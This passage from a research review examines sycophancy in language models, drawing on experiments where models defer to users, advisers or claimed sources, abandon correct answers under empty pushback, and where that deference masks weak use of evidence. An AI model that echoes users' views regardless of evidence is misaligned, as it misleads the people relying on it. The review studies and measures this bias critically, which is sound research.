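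It is also doubtful that these results apply to stronger models. Four of the six models tested have 14 billion parameters or fewer, GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest, was the small model in its family. All six had to reply with only a number. In the tests against Bayes' rule, the models that under-updated were mostly smaller ones answering immediately. Several stronger models over-reacted when they had to judge the strength of the evidence themselves, as the models in *BASIL* did.

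## Experiments that challenge a model's first answer

*BASIL* gave the user's opinion no weight as evidence, because nobody knew how often such users are right. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind and University College London avoided this problem by telling the model exactly how accurate its adviser was. They found two opposite biases in the same models. In two of the models, the biases largely cancelled out when both applied.

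### Advice of known accuracy

The experiment has two turns. In the first, the model answers a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers measure its confidence using the token probabilities of "a" and "b", rescaled to match the model's accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, the open Google model they focused on, answered about 76 percent of the questions correctly.

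In the second turn, the prompt describes a fictitious adviser, another language model with a stated accuracy of between 50 and 100 percent on these questions. The adviser agrees with the first answer, disagrees with it, or gives "neutral" advice, in which "xx" replaces its answer. The conversation either shows the model's own first answer or replaces that with "xx" too. Hiding the answer removes it completely because the model, unlike a person, can't remember anything outside the text it is given. The model then gives a final answer, and the researchers record its new confidence in the option it chose first, even if it has switched.

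Because the prompt states the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule determines how much the model's confidence should change. Suppose the model is 75 percent confident in its first answer (odds of 3 to 1) and an adviser with 80 percent accuracy disagrees. The adviser is four times as likely to disagree if the first answer is wrong as if it is right, so the odds should fall to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent.

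The table gives the average signed error in the model's confidence in its first answer. A plus sign means overconfidence, and a minus sign means underconfidence.

| First answer and advice | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, neutral | +0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| Shown, neutral | +0.210 | +0.144 | +0.136 |
| Hidden, opposing | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Shown, opposing | +0.086 | +0.007 | −0.250 |

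When Gemma 3 12B saw its own answer and received no advice, its confidence was 0.210 too high, although it had learned nothing new. When its answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was 0.300 too low. When it saw its answer and the adviser disagreed, its confidence was only 0.086 too high. Gemma 3 27B's error was even smaller in that last condition, and a researcher who tested only that condition might conclude that the model weighs advice almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

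The cancellation does not occur in every model. GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.250 too low when its first answer was in view, and the model switched answers in 84 percent of those cases, compared with 39 percent for each Gemma model.

The score is also an average of signed differences, so +0.007 doesn't mean that individual answers were accurate.

### Do the two biases interact?

If the two errors added up, Gemma 3 12B's error with both biases present would be 0.210 − 0.300 = −0.090. The actual error was +0.086, so the biases interact on the probability scale.

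The two effects may not interact much in log odds, the scale on which the earlier formula adds them. In the example above, suppose that seeing its own answer multiplies the model's odds by 8, and that the adviser's disagreement divides them by 24 instead of 4. When the model sees its answer and gets neutral advice, its confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.96, an error of +0.21. When its answer is hidden and the advice is opposing, its confidence falls to 0.11, an error of −0.32. When it sees its answer and gets opposing advice, its confidence is 0.50, an error of +0.07. These invented numbers come close to all three of Gemma's errors without any interaction in log odds.

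A regression by Kumaran and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They modeled Gemma 3 12B's confidence on four-option factual questions as a sum of effects in log odds. Opposing advice had a weight of 3.13 when the first answer was hidden and 2.82 when it was visible, only about 10% lower. A researcher who adds up errors in probability to look for compensating errors could therefore predict the wrong sign, as happens here.

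Kumaran (2026), *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives some support for using token probabilities. It found that they tracked whether an answer was correct, while stated confidence was a better guide to whether the model would stand by it. But the wording around an answer can change its token probability, and the rescaling was based only on the first turn. The condition with the answer hidden and neutral advice tests whether the new prompt alone shifts confidence. Gemma 3 12B's confidence barely changes. GPT-4o's falls by 0.154 even though the advice gives it no new information, so part of its apparent reaction to advice may come from the change of prompt.

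### Where the biases come from

The first bias depends on the answer being the model's own. In another experiment, the prompt attributed the visible first answer to a different model. Gemma 3 12B then changed the answer 33.2 percent of the time, close to the 31.3 percent when the answer was hidden. Ordinary anchoring would not depend on who gave the answer. The result also fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own.

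The model was also doing more than copying its first answer. On the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's correct first answer with the wrong one. The model changed these planted answers 74.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.8 percent for its real answers.

The second bias is overreaction to disagreement. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved Gemma 3 12B's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it only 1.10 times as far. Disagreement from an adviser with 50 percent accuracy should have no effect, because its advice is no better than a coin flip. But the model usually switched its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77.

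Some of the difference between opposing and supporting advice comes from measuring updates as changes in probability. If the model in the example multiplies its odds by 24 instead of 4, its probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99 rather than 0.92, which is 1.4 times the correct update. If it divides its odds by 24 instead of 4, the change is 2.0 times the correct update.

The prompt also mentions that the adviser was trained on the same dataset. A careful reader might expect the two models to make some of the same mistakes, which would make agreement less informative. If an adviser with 80 percent accuracy is right on 87 percent of the questions that the model gets right and 59 percent of the others, its agreement multiplies the odds that the model's answer is right by only 2.1, while its disagreement still divides them by 4.5. Neither point explains why the model moved much too far in response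 to opposing advice.

The adviser in this experiment is another model rather than the user, so the excess is not sycophancy in the sense used so far. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too ready to defer to a user or any other agent. They also point out that sycophancy usually inflates the effect of agreement as well as disagreement, a pattern they did not find. Their experiment is good evidence that two opposite errors can cancel in one model, but it doesn't show whether a user's disagreement has the same effect as an adviser's.

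### What a count of abandoned answers leaves out

Users seldom state their accuracy and more often ask "Are you sure?" without giving a reason. Such a challenge can still be evidence that the answer is wrong. If users challenge 30 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of right ones, a challenge divides the odds that the answer is right by 3. In most experiments, however, the researcher challenges every answer, so the challenge is no evidence of which answers are wrong. Any warranted change must then come from the model reconsidering the question.

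Many studies of pushback count only how often the model abandons a correct answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), for example, concentrates on changes from right to wrong, although its test records changes in both directions. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on that count, however many of them were wrong. *Certainty robustness* (2026) describes a better ideal, in which a challenged model keeps its correct answers and changes only the wrong ones.

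*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put questions in mathematics and medicine to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and then disputed their answers. The rebuttals came in four strengths: a bare contradiction, a claim of expertise, an argument and a made-up citation. A change from wrong to right counts as "progressive" sycophancy and a change from right to wrong as "regressive". Of 15,345 graded replies, 43.52 percent were progressive and 14.66 percent regressive. Models correcting their mistakes therefore account for most of the reported 58.19 percent sycophancy rate.

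Both figures are hard to interpret because they are shares of all replies. If the first answer had been wrong half the time, the models would have corrected 87 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 29 percent of their right ones. If it had been wrong 70 percent of the time, they would have corrected 62 percent and abandoned 49 percent. A harder set of questions can therefore change the balance between the two kinds of sycophancy even if the models respond to pressure in the same way.

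The name "progressive sycophancy" is also questionable. *FIGS* (2026) objects that *SycEval* uses one label for both giving in to empty pressure and accepting a valid correction. When the model's first answer was wrong, *SycEval*'s rebuttals argued for the right one, so a progressive change might be deference that happened to produce the right answer or a reasonable response to a good argument. Fanous and colleagues report that plain contradictions produced the most progressive changes and false citations the most regressive ones, but neither result distinguishes between the two explanations.

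### How reply length changes the result

A challenge that gives no reasons can help or harm the same model, depending on how much the model may write before its final answer. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) asked four small open models four-option multiple-choice questions and read each first answer from the token probabilities, with no reasoning beforehand. The user then objected: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model wrote a reply of limited length, and Lee read its final answer the same way.

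The table shows four cases, each with a short and a long limit. MMLU is a broad collection of exam questions, and ARC is a set of school science questions. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| Model and questions | Limit in tokens | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
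| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7* |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6* |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8* |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9* |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |

With room for a full reply, Qwen3 4B abandoned about 90 of its 660 right answers on MMLU and corrected about 147 of its 340 wrong ones. The longer limit raised the share of right answers it abandoned from 8.4 to 13.6 percent, so anyone counting only those answers would conclude that the change had made the model worse.

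Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model abandons and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is then

(1 − a) × c − a × k.

An empty challenge helps if the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c/(c + k). For Qwen3 4B on MMLU, this threshold was 59 percent with short replies and 76 percent with long ones. The model was initially right about 66 percent of the time, so the challenge lowered its estimated accuracy with short replies and raised it with long ones. More accurate models stand to lose more. With the same c and k as Qwen3 4B's long replies, a model that started at 92 percent would lose 9 points. OLMo 2 7B on ARC started at 76.6 percent, just above its threshold of 74.2 percent, and lost an estimated 1.2 points even with full replies, though this may be due to chance.

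Most rebuttals in *SycEval* end with a demand for a "CONCISE" response, which may put its models closer to the short-reply case. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) moved this demand from the rebuttal into the original question. Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the rebuttal grew from about 175 characters to 509. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 54.7 to 42.8 percent, but it corrected hardly any more of its wrong ones. Lee, by contrast, found that longer replies led to many more corrections but no consistent fall in abandoned right answers. The two studies used different models and questions, and Gupta and colleagues didn't set out to vary reply length. Still, it would be premature to assume that longer replies always lead to many more corrections.

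### Luck, a second attempt or deference

To correct itself, a model has to drop its first answer and then arrive at the right one. After an empty challenge, the model may drop its answer out of deference to the user's disapproval, but deference can't lead it to the right answer when the user has named no alternative. The exception is a question with only two options, as in the latitude experiment, where dropping the wrong answer leaves only the right one. Researchers therefore can't use such questions to distinguish deference from other explanations.

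Luck is easier to rule out when a question has four options. A model that dropped every wrong answer and picked at random from the other three options would be right a third of the time. With long replies, both Qwen3 models corrected more than 43 percent of their wrong answers, which random switching cannot explain. OLMo's result is less clear because it corrected 33.7 percent, close to the rate expected by chance. A stricter check would compare the corrections with the model's second-ranked option from the first turn, since that option is often a better guess than a random one.

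That leaves a second attempt at the question as the most likely explanation for the corrections in Lee's experiment. The model gave its first answer without reasoning, so its first chance to reason came after the challenge. Lee had no condition in which the model could reason at the same length without being challenged, so the extra reasoning alone might have produced the corrections.

Lee looked for the difference inside the models. After training a simple classifier on a model's internal state just after the challenge to predict which wrong answers the model would correct, Lee used it to predict which right answers the model would abandon. With short replies, the classifier's predictions were better than those based only on the model's initial confidence, so a common tendency to switch seems to drive both outcomes. With long replies, they were no better, as expected if the reasoning in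 the reply decides the final answer, rather than the initial tendency to give way.

When a model has no room to reason, making it abandon fewer right answers can also make it correct fewer wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3 4B's internal state in a direction associated with keeping its answer and had it reply immediately. The model went from abandoning 6.1 percent of its right answers to abandoning none, but it also went from correcting 13.8 percent of its wrong answers to correcting 1.5 percent, and its accuracy did not change. Training a model not to yield to pressure could also make it correct fewer of its mistakes.

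Comparing four kinds of follow-up, with the same amount of reasoning allowed after each, would distinguish between the explanations more directly. The table shows the expected results when the model's first answer to a four-option question was wrong.

| The user's second message | If a second attempt causes the corrections | If deference causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to work through the question again | About as many as after an empty challenge | Few |
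| Objects but names no answer | Many | Some, at the rate of guessing among the other options |
| Objects and names another wrong option | Still a good number | Almost none |
| Objects and names the right option | Somewhat more than without the name | Nearly all |

Gupta and colleagues compared the second and fourth kinds. The table below gives the share of wrong answers corrected when the user named the right option, and the share of right answers abandoned when the user named a wrong one. For comparison, it also gives both shares when the user made the same objection without naming an option.

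| Model | Wrong answers corrected, no name | Wrong answers corrected, right option named | Right answers abandoned, no name | Right answers abandoned, wrong option named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.1% | 77.8% | 18.5% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 96.0% | 29.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.8% | 42.4% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

For the first two models, most of the additional corrections look like deference, because naming an option also made them abandon many more right answers. Some of the effect may come just from repeating the option's letter, the bias described earlier.

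Qwen3 4B's results are harder to interpret. Naming an option tripled its corrections but did not make it abandon more right answers. The model may have recognised good suggestions, or it may have been less sure of the answers it got wrong and so willing to follow any suggestion on those questions. Naming a second wrong option on the same questions would distinguish these explanations, but Gupta and colleagues always named the right option when the model had been wrong.

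In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni come closer to that test. They gave 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions, once plainly and once with a supposed expert's claim that a wrong option was correct. Because the expert was always wrong, a model that corrected its answer can't have been agreeing with the expert. GPT-5 got 101 questions wrong at first and corrected 14 of them, but it also lost 10 of its right answers, so its accuracy rose only from 92.2 to 92.5 percent. The much older GPT-4 corrected one of its 363 wrong answers and adopted the false claim in 80 percent of cases. GPT-5's corrections may reflect closer attention to the question, but a net gain of four questions could easily be chance. The two prompts were also separate, so the model never saw its first answer and had no commitment to defend.

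A second attempt seems to help very little on factual questions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested all four kinds of follow-up on questions with short answers. In every full-size test that Tran kept, naming the right answer corrected at least four times as many errors as asking again or agreeing. Empty challenges made models drop right answers but corrected almost no wrong ones.

Tran then tracked 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked a second time. Asking several more times corrected two of them, starting a new chat corrected none, and supplying the right answer corrected between 75 and 95 percent, depending on the wording. A retrieved sentence corrected at least two thirds of such errors if it contained the answer, but usually no more than 12 percent if it didn't.

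These results are compatible with Lee's. A model that doesn't know who won an award can't work it out by thinking longer, but it can work out many exam questions on a second attempt, and the listed options always include the right answer. When asking the model to answer again, Tran also requested a brief reply and told it not to change its answer unless it was sure it had been wrong, which left little room for a second attempt. Nobody has run Tran's full set of follow-ups on reasoning questions with replies as long as Lee's. Until someone does, a correct answer after an empty challenge is weak evidence that the challenge, rather than the chance to think longer, produced it.

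## Experiments that vary who makes the claim

Many users know things beyond the evidence the model has seen, and some of the model's deference to them is warranted. The arithmetic of compensating errors was based on the assumption that users have no such knowledge.

### What a user's opinion is worth

Suppose a user endorses 75 percent of true claims of this kind and 25 percent of false ones, and their mistakes are independent of the other evidence. Their agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 3. In the running example, the prior odds are even and the other evidence has a ratio of 9, so the odds become 27 to 1 and the benchmark is 0.96. The model that answered 0.90 matched the benchmark when the user's view carried no information, but it has under-updated with this user.

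| | User agrees | User disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, user's view worthless | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark, user right three times in four | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model without the deference | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Model without the under-updating | 0.96 | 0.75 |

When the user is better informed, the model defers by exactly the right amount, so its deference doesn't offset its under-updating. Its odds are too low by a factor of 3 whichever side the user takes, and fixing the under-updating makes both answers correct. If the deference is removed instead, the answer is correct only when the user disagrees, and only by accident. In that case the model leaves out both the user's opinion against the claim and half of the evidence for it, and the two errors cancel.

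In general, if v is the log of the opinion's likelihood ratio, only s − v is sycophancy, and the error is (s − v) × u − (1 − c) × e.

An opinion is stronger evidence when there are more options to choose from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) calculates its weight as the log odds that the source is right, plus the log of the number of wrong options if the source's mistakes are spread evenly among them. On a four-option question, the opinion of a user who is right three times in four therefore multiplies the odds of the named answer over any other by 9. The factor is smaller if the user names a wrong answer that people often choose.

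Opinions that are usually right can still make a model less accurate if it handles them badly. In an invented example, a model gets 80 percent of questions right by itself, 95 percent when the user names the right answer and 30 percent when the user names a wrong one. A user who is right three times in four lowers its accuracy to 79 percent. If a weaker model's figures were 50, 90 and 20 percent, the same user would raise its accuracy to 73 percent. Kawada and Kellis found the same pattern in tests of twelve open models, where identical suggestions could help weaker models and harm stronger ones.

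### Opinions that repeat the evidence

If the user points out that the buyer asked about picking up the car, and the transcript already contains that question, the remark adds no new evidence. Many opinions fall between repetition and independent judgement. Someone who has read the same transcript may have noticed a detail the model missed, but may also have been misled by the same things as the model.

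Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated the value of such overlapping reports. In their test, two sources each issue three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, one report gives a probability of 0.65. A second report that agrees raises it to 0.78 if the two are independent. If both come from one source, the second raises it only to 0.72 when their correctness has a correlation of 0.3, and to 0.68 when the correlation is 0.6. A second report that copies the first leaves the probability at 0.65.

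The prompt described how the reports arose, including their correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both at low reasoning effort, weighted the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5, without reasoning, treated three copies as worth 2.9 reports. GPT-6 Luna, also without reasoning, moved only about 28 percent as far from the prior as the evidence warranted.

Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but hurt it when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the rule perfectly when the reports were independent, and their answers got worse because they discarded good evidence. A blanket instruction to ignore users' opinions would carry the same risk. Users rarely explain how their opinion relates to the rest of the prompt, so a model normally has to guess the overlap that Shao and colleagues spelled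 out in this test.

### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether a claim has to come from the user to change a model's answer. They gave two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) multiple-choice questions that each model could answer correctly. They then added one sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had picked as the most plausible. The sentence attributed the claim to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), to a neutral third party such as a friend, or to a credible source such as a professor or a textbook.

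All three kinds of source changed the models' answers, but credible sources did so far more often than users, and users more often than neutral third parties. If the deference were only sycophancy toward the user, a professor's claim should have had little effect, so much of it must come from a more general tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. It is harder to justify why users had more influence than third parties, since neither offers any support for the claim. *BASIL* found a similar difference. The difference may be a specifically social effect, although a user who relays a friend's answer hasn't necessarily endorsed it.

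In a second experiment, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, and the models followed more accurate sources more often. This is the right direction, but it doesn't show that the models moved by the right amount. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, most of which have ten options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and the tempting wrong one 0.05. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly, Bayes' rule gives these odds for the wrong answer against the right one:

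| Source's accuracy | Likelihood ratio | Resulting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.25 | 1 to 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 1 to 2 |
| 90% | 81 | 4.5 to 1 |

The model should therefore switch to the wrong answer when the 90 percent source names it, and only then. Shapira and colleagues also judge an update by the support available at the time, not by whether it turns out to be correct. But if the model had started with 0.99 confidence in its original answer and only 0.005 in the wrong one, even the 90 percent source shouldn't have changed its answer. Counting switched answers can't distinguish these cases unless we also know the model's initial confidence.

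The researchers also had the user and another source each back a different wrong answer. When models abandoned the right answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, often by a large margin. A model seeking approval should have sided with the user more often. In a further comparison, an answer returned by a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but a user's report that the tool had returned it moved most models nearly as much. Kawada and Kellis warn that if a model judges a source only from the text, anyone who can write that text can claim the source's authority.

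### Answers that the user will never see

A user can be both the source of a claim and the audience for the answer. To separate these roles, Shapira and colleagues told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

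The models might have ignored the instructions about the audience, so the researchers tested whether the models understood who the audience was and could act on it. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and added a side decision in which one option earned points only if the user received the reply.

The result counts against the idea that models have a better answer but tell users what they want to hear. Training on human approval could still be the cause, because it could have created a habit of agreement that persists even when there is no user to please. Telling the models in both conditions that only correctness counted may also have removed the incentive to please that the experiment was meant to detect.

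The general habit may not deserve to be called "updating", either. Kawada and Kellis asked open models to judge a proposed answer in one trial and to solve the same problem with that answer in the prompt in another. On logic problems, models adopted 93 to 100 percent of the invalid answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. A model weighing the proposed answer as evidence would have applied the same check while solving the problem.

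Their arithmetic tests suggest one reason for such large shifts. When someone proposed an answer, the nine models tested gave their own earlier beliefs only 0.20 to 0.65 of the proper weight in log odds. At a weight of 0.4, a model's odds in favour of its own answer fall from 99 to 1 to about 6 to 1 before it counts the proposal. The formula for compensating errors leaves out this third error.

Shapira and colleagues measured shifts in log odds for two small open models. When a user asserted a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 8B's log odds for that answer rose by 5.59 on average, which multiplies the odds by nearly 270. The questions had four or five options, so that much weight would be justified only if the user was right about 99 percent of the time. A source described as reliable raised the log odds by 6.49, which multiplies the odds by only about two and a half times as much as the user's claim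 did.

Frontier models differ widely in how readily they accept a suggested answer. In a set where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 percent of suggestions from users and 27 percent of those from credible sources. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78 and 98 percent. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected most of the suggestions from credible sources, which it had good reason to accept. Shapira and colleagues note that such differences could reflect how firmly each model holds its first answer.

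### How much current models defer

Those experiments asked models for a single option letter, but most users get prose. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured deference in ordinary replies. They wrote 349 claims on subjects from nutrition to the paranormal, and had two models write about 32 realistic user messages for each claim, ranging from sceptical to convinced. The same two models then read each message and each reply and estimated what its author would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the claim were true. The researchers used this price as the probability that the text expressed.

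The Pander Score is the slope of the reply's log odds on the user's log odds, calculated separately for each claim, averaged across claims and multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the support expressed in the replies doesn't follow the user's stance. A score of 100 would be correct if the user were well calibrated, had started from even odds and had evidence that was entirely new to the model, because the model should then add the user's log odds to its own. The researchers chose claims on which users were unlikely to know anything new to the model, and removed messages that contained fresh evidence or arguments, so the correct score should be close to 0.

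They tested 18 models. The table gives the scores of the leading model from each developer as of August 2026.

| Model | In conversation | When assigned a task |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |
| Inkling | +18 | +45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Kimi K3 | +7 | +24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |

Suppose a model would give a claim a probability of 0.50 when replying to a neutral user, and another user's message suggests 0.90. In conversation with that second user, GLM-5.2 would express about 0.65 and Claude Fable 5 about 0.51. If the user instead assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the figures would be 0.82 and 0.60.

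All 18 models deferred more when given a task. Some of this could be ordinary helpfulness, since a person who asks for talking points for a debate doesn't want the premise challenged. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered. In their example, a doctor says that a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge, a premise the model should question.

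The rankings are reliable, but the scores are less certain. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on GPT-5.4-mini's messages than on Gemini 3 Flash's, a difference as large as many of the scores. A model that never updated would also score near 0.

Even Claude Fable 5's score of +1 partly reflects averaging across subjects. Its conversational score was +17 on moral claims and +11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition. A negative score means that the replies leaned away from the user. Each figure is rough because there were only about 50 claims per subject, but deference on some subjects can evidently offset leaning away on others.

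### Where masking can still occur

Deference can mask under-updating only in a model that does both, and the strongest models now do little of either in ordinary conversation. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined evidence almost perfectly when the prompt supplied the numbers, and the August flagships from Anthropic and OpenAI had conversational scores of +1 and +7.

Masking is more likely when a user assigns a task. In the running example, the benchmark is 0.90 and the model reaches only 0.75 by itself. If the user's message suggests a probability of 0.90, GLM-5.2 would answer 0.85 with its conversational slope and 0.93 with its slope for tasks, both closer to the benchmark than 0.75. Fable 5 would answer 0.82 with its slope for tasks. These figures assume that slopes measured without new evidence also apply when there is new evidence, which nobody has tested.

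Fast models that answer without reasoning are the most likely to under-update, as GPT-6 Luna did. It is unknown whether Luna also defers to users enough to hide this, because Botas and colleagues didn't test it. Deference could plausibly hide under-updating when a cheap model summarises evidence for a user who has already stated the conclusion.

The link between deference and updating on credible sources makes masking less likely. If models that defer readily also update readily, the most deferential models will under-update the least. But accepting someone's answer isn't the same as responding to evidence. Claude Opus 5 rejected most suggested answers, yet it over-reacted to experimental results in the biology task of Igoe and colleagues. Another model could accept most suggested answers and under-react to evidence, in which case its deference could mask the under-updating.

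### When users count their own opinion twice

An answer that deference has corrected can still mislead the user. Suppose a user's hunch gives a claim odds of 3 to 1, and there is no other evidence. The deferential model in the example answers 0.75, based only on the hunch. If the user treats this as an independent second opinion, they multiply 3 by 3 and get odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90, without having learned anything.

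This can happen even when the deference is justified. If the user is right three times in four and the other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct answer is 0.96, which already includes the user's opinion. A user who doesn't realise this and counts their opinion again ends up at 0.99. A model may be more useful if it states what the other evidence supports by itself, 0.90 in this case, or makes clear that its answer includes the user's view.

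Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a related form of double counting, in which the chatbot supplies examples that fit the user's guess and the user mistakes them for a fair sample. Suppose the initial evidence makes one explanation 60 percent likely and a rival 40 percent, and users adopt them in those proportions. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across users stays at 60 and 40, because the examples have exactly the mix that users expect. But users who keep to their guess become more and more certain of it. Eventually about 60 percent are sure of the first explanation and 40 percent of the second, whichever is true, whereas a fair sample would have led them all to the right one.

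In a test of the idea, 557 people worked on a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their guess and how confident they were, and it gave them further sequences. For someone who guessed "increases by 2", the sequence 8-10-12 fits both the guess and the rule, while 2-8-14 fits only the rule.

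| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, although they were also the most likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating. The task was abstract and had low stakes. The chatbot's examples were all true, but it did harm by leaving others out.

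Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a broader test in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and found a better outcome. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting share prices, and recorded each person's initial leaning before some of them talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and improved accuracy on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

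A version of the chatbot told to be more sycophantic weakened this benefit but didn't make choices more polarized than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a flattering adviser tells people things they hadn't considered. In the number puzzle, by contrast, the sequences were the only new information, so people had little else to learn from when the choice of sequences was biased. Echoing a user's opinion therefore probably does the most harm when the model adds little of its own, as when it uses the evidence poorly and relies on the user's view to compensate.

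## What happens when one bias is removed

If deferring to the user makes up for a model's weak use of evidence, training the model to stop deferring could make some of its answers worse. How much worse depends on how the two biases are connected.

Deference and under-updating may be separate faults. Removing the deference would then leave the under-updating unchanged and make it visible. Alternatively, both may depend on how readily the model changes an answer. Making the model less ready to change its answers would cause it to give in to users less often, but also to respond less to good evidence.

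The table applies both hypotheses to the running example, in which the prior odds are even, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 9 and the correct answer is 0.90. The treatment halves the model's deference in log odds. If the biases share a cause, it also halves the model's response to evidence.

| | No user view | User agrees | User disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
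| After treatment, separate biases | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| After treatment, shared cause | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Both hypotheses predict a worse answer when the user agrees with the evidence, so testing only that case can't distinguish them. Testing the model without a user view can, because its answer gets worse only if the biases share a cause. If they do, the treatment doesn't help even when the user disagrees with the evidence, since the model gives less weight to both the user's view and the evidence.

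### Training a model to resist pressure

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, using four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A model answers a question and then receives one of two messages. One applies pressure by naming a wrong answer and asking "Are you sure?" The other is a reference note that supports the right answer. The researchers count how often pressure makes the model abandon a right answer, which they call unsupported yielding, and how often the note makes it correct a wrong one.

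Even before training, the two rates didn't always go together, so a model can evidently resist pressure and still use a good note. On AQuA, a set of mathematical word problems with five options, Llama 3.1 8B yielded on 87.1 percent of its right answers and corrected 79.8 percent of its wrong ones. Qwen3 8B yielded on only 3.9 percent of its right answers but still corrected 67.3 percent of its wrong ones.

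The models also treated users inconsistently. They often deferred to a user's bare assertion, but every model corrected fewer of its answers when the same reference note began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim. The average drop was between 7 and 15 percentage points.

Ma and colleagues then trained each model in three ways using direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one reply in each pair it is shown. Pressure training taught the model to keep right answers when the user objected. Evidence training taught it to correct wrong answers after reading a note. Joint training combined both sets of examples. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. The first number in each cell is the change in yielding (a fall is better), and the second is the change in corrections after a neutral note (a rise is better).

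| Questions | Pressure training | Evidence training | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 / +0.1 | +20.7 / +7.8 | −20.8 / +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | −41.9 / +9.6 | −26.4 / +11.5 | −46.9 / +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | −32.9 / −53.7 | +4.2 / −12.5 | −26.4 / +0.9 |
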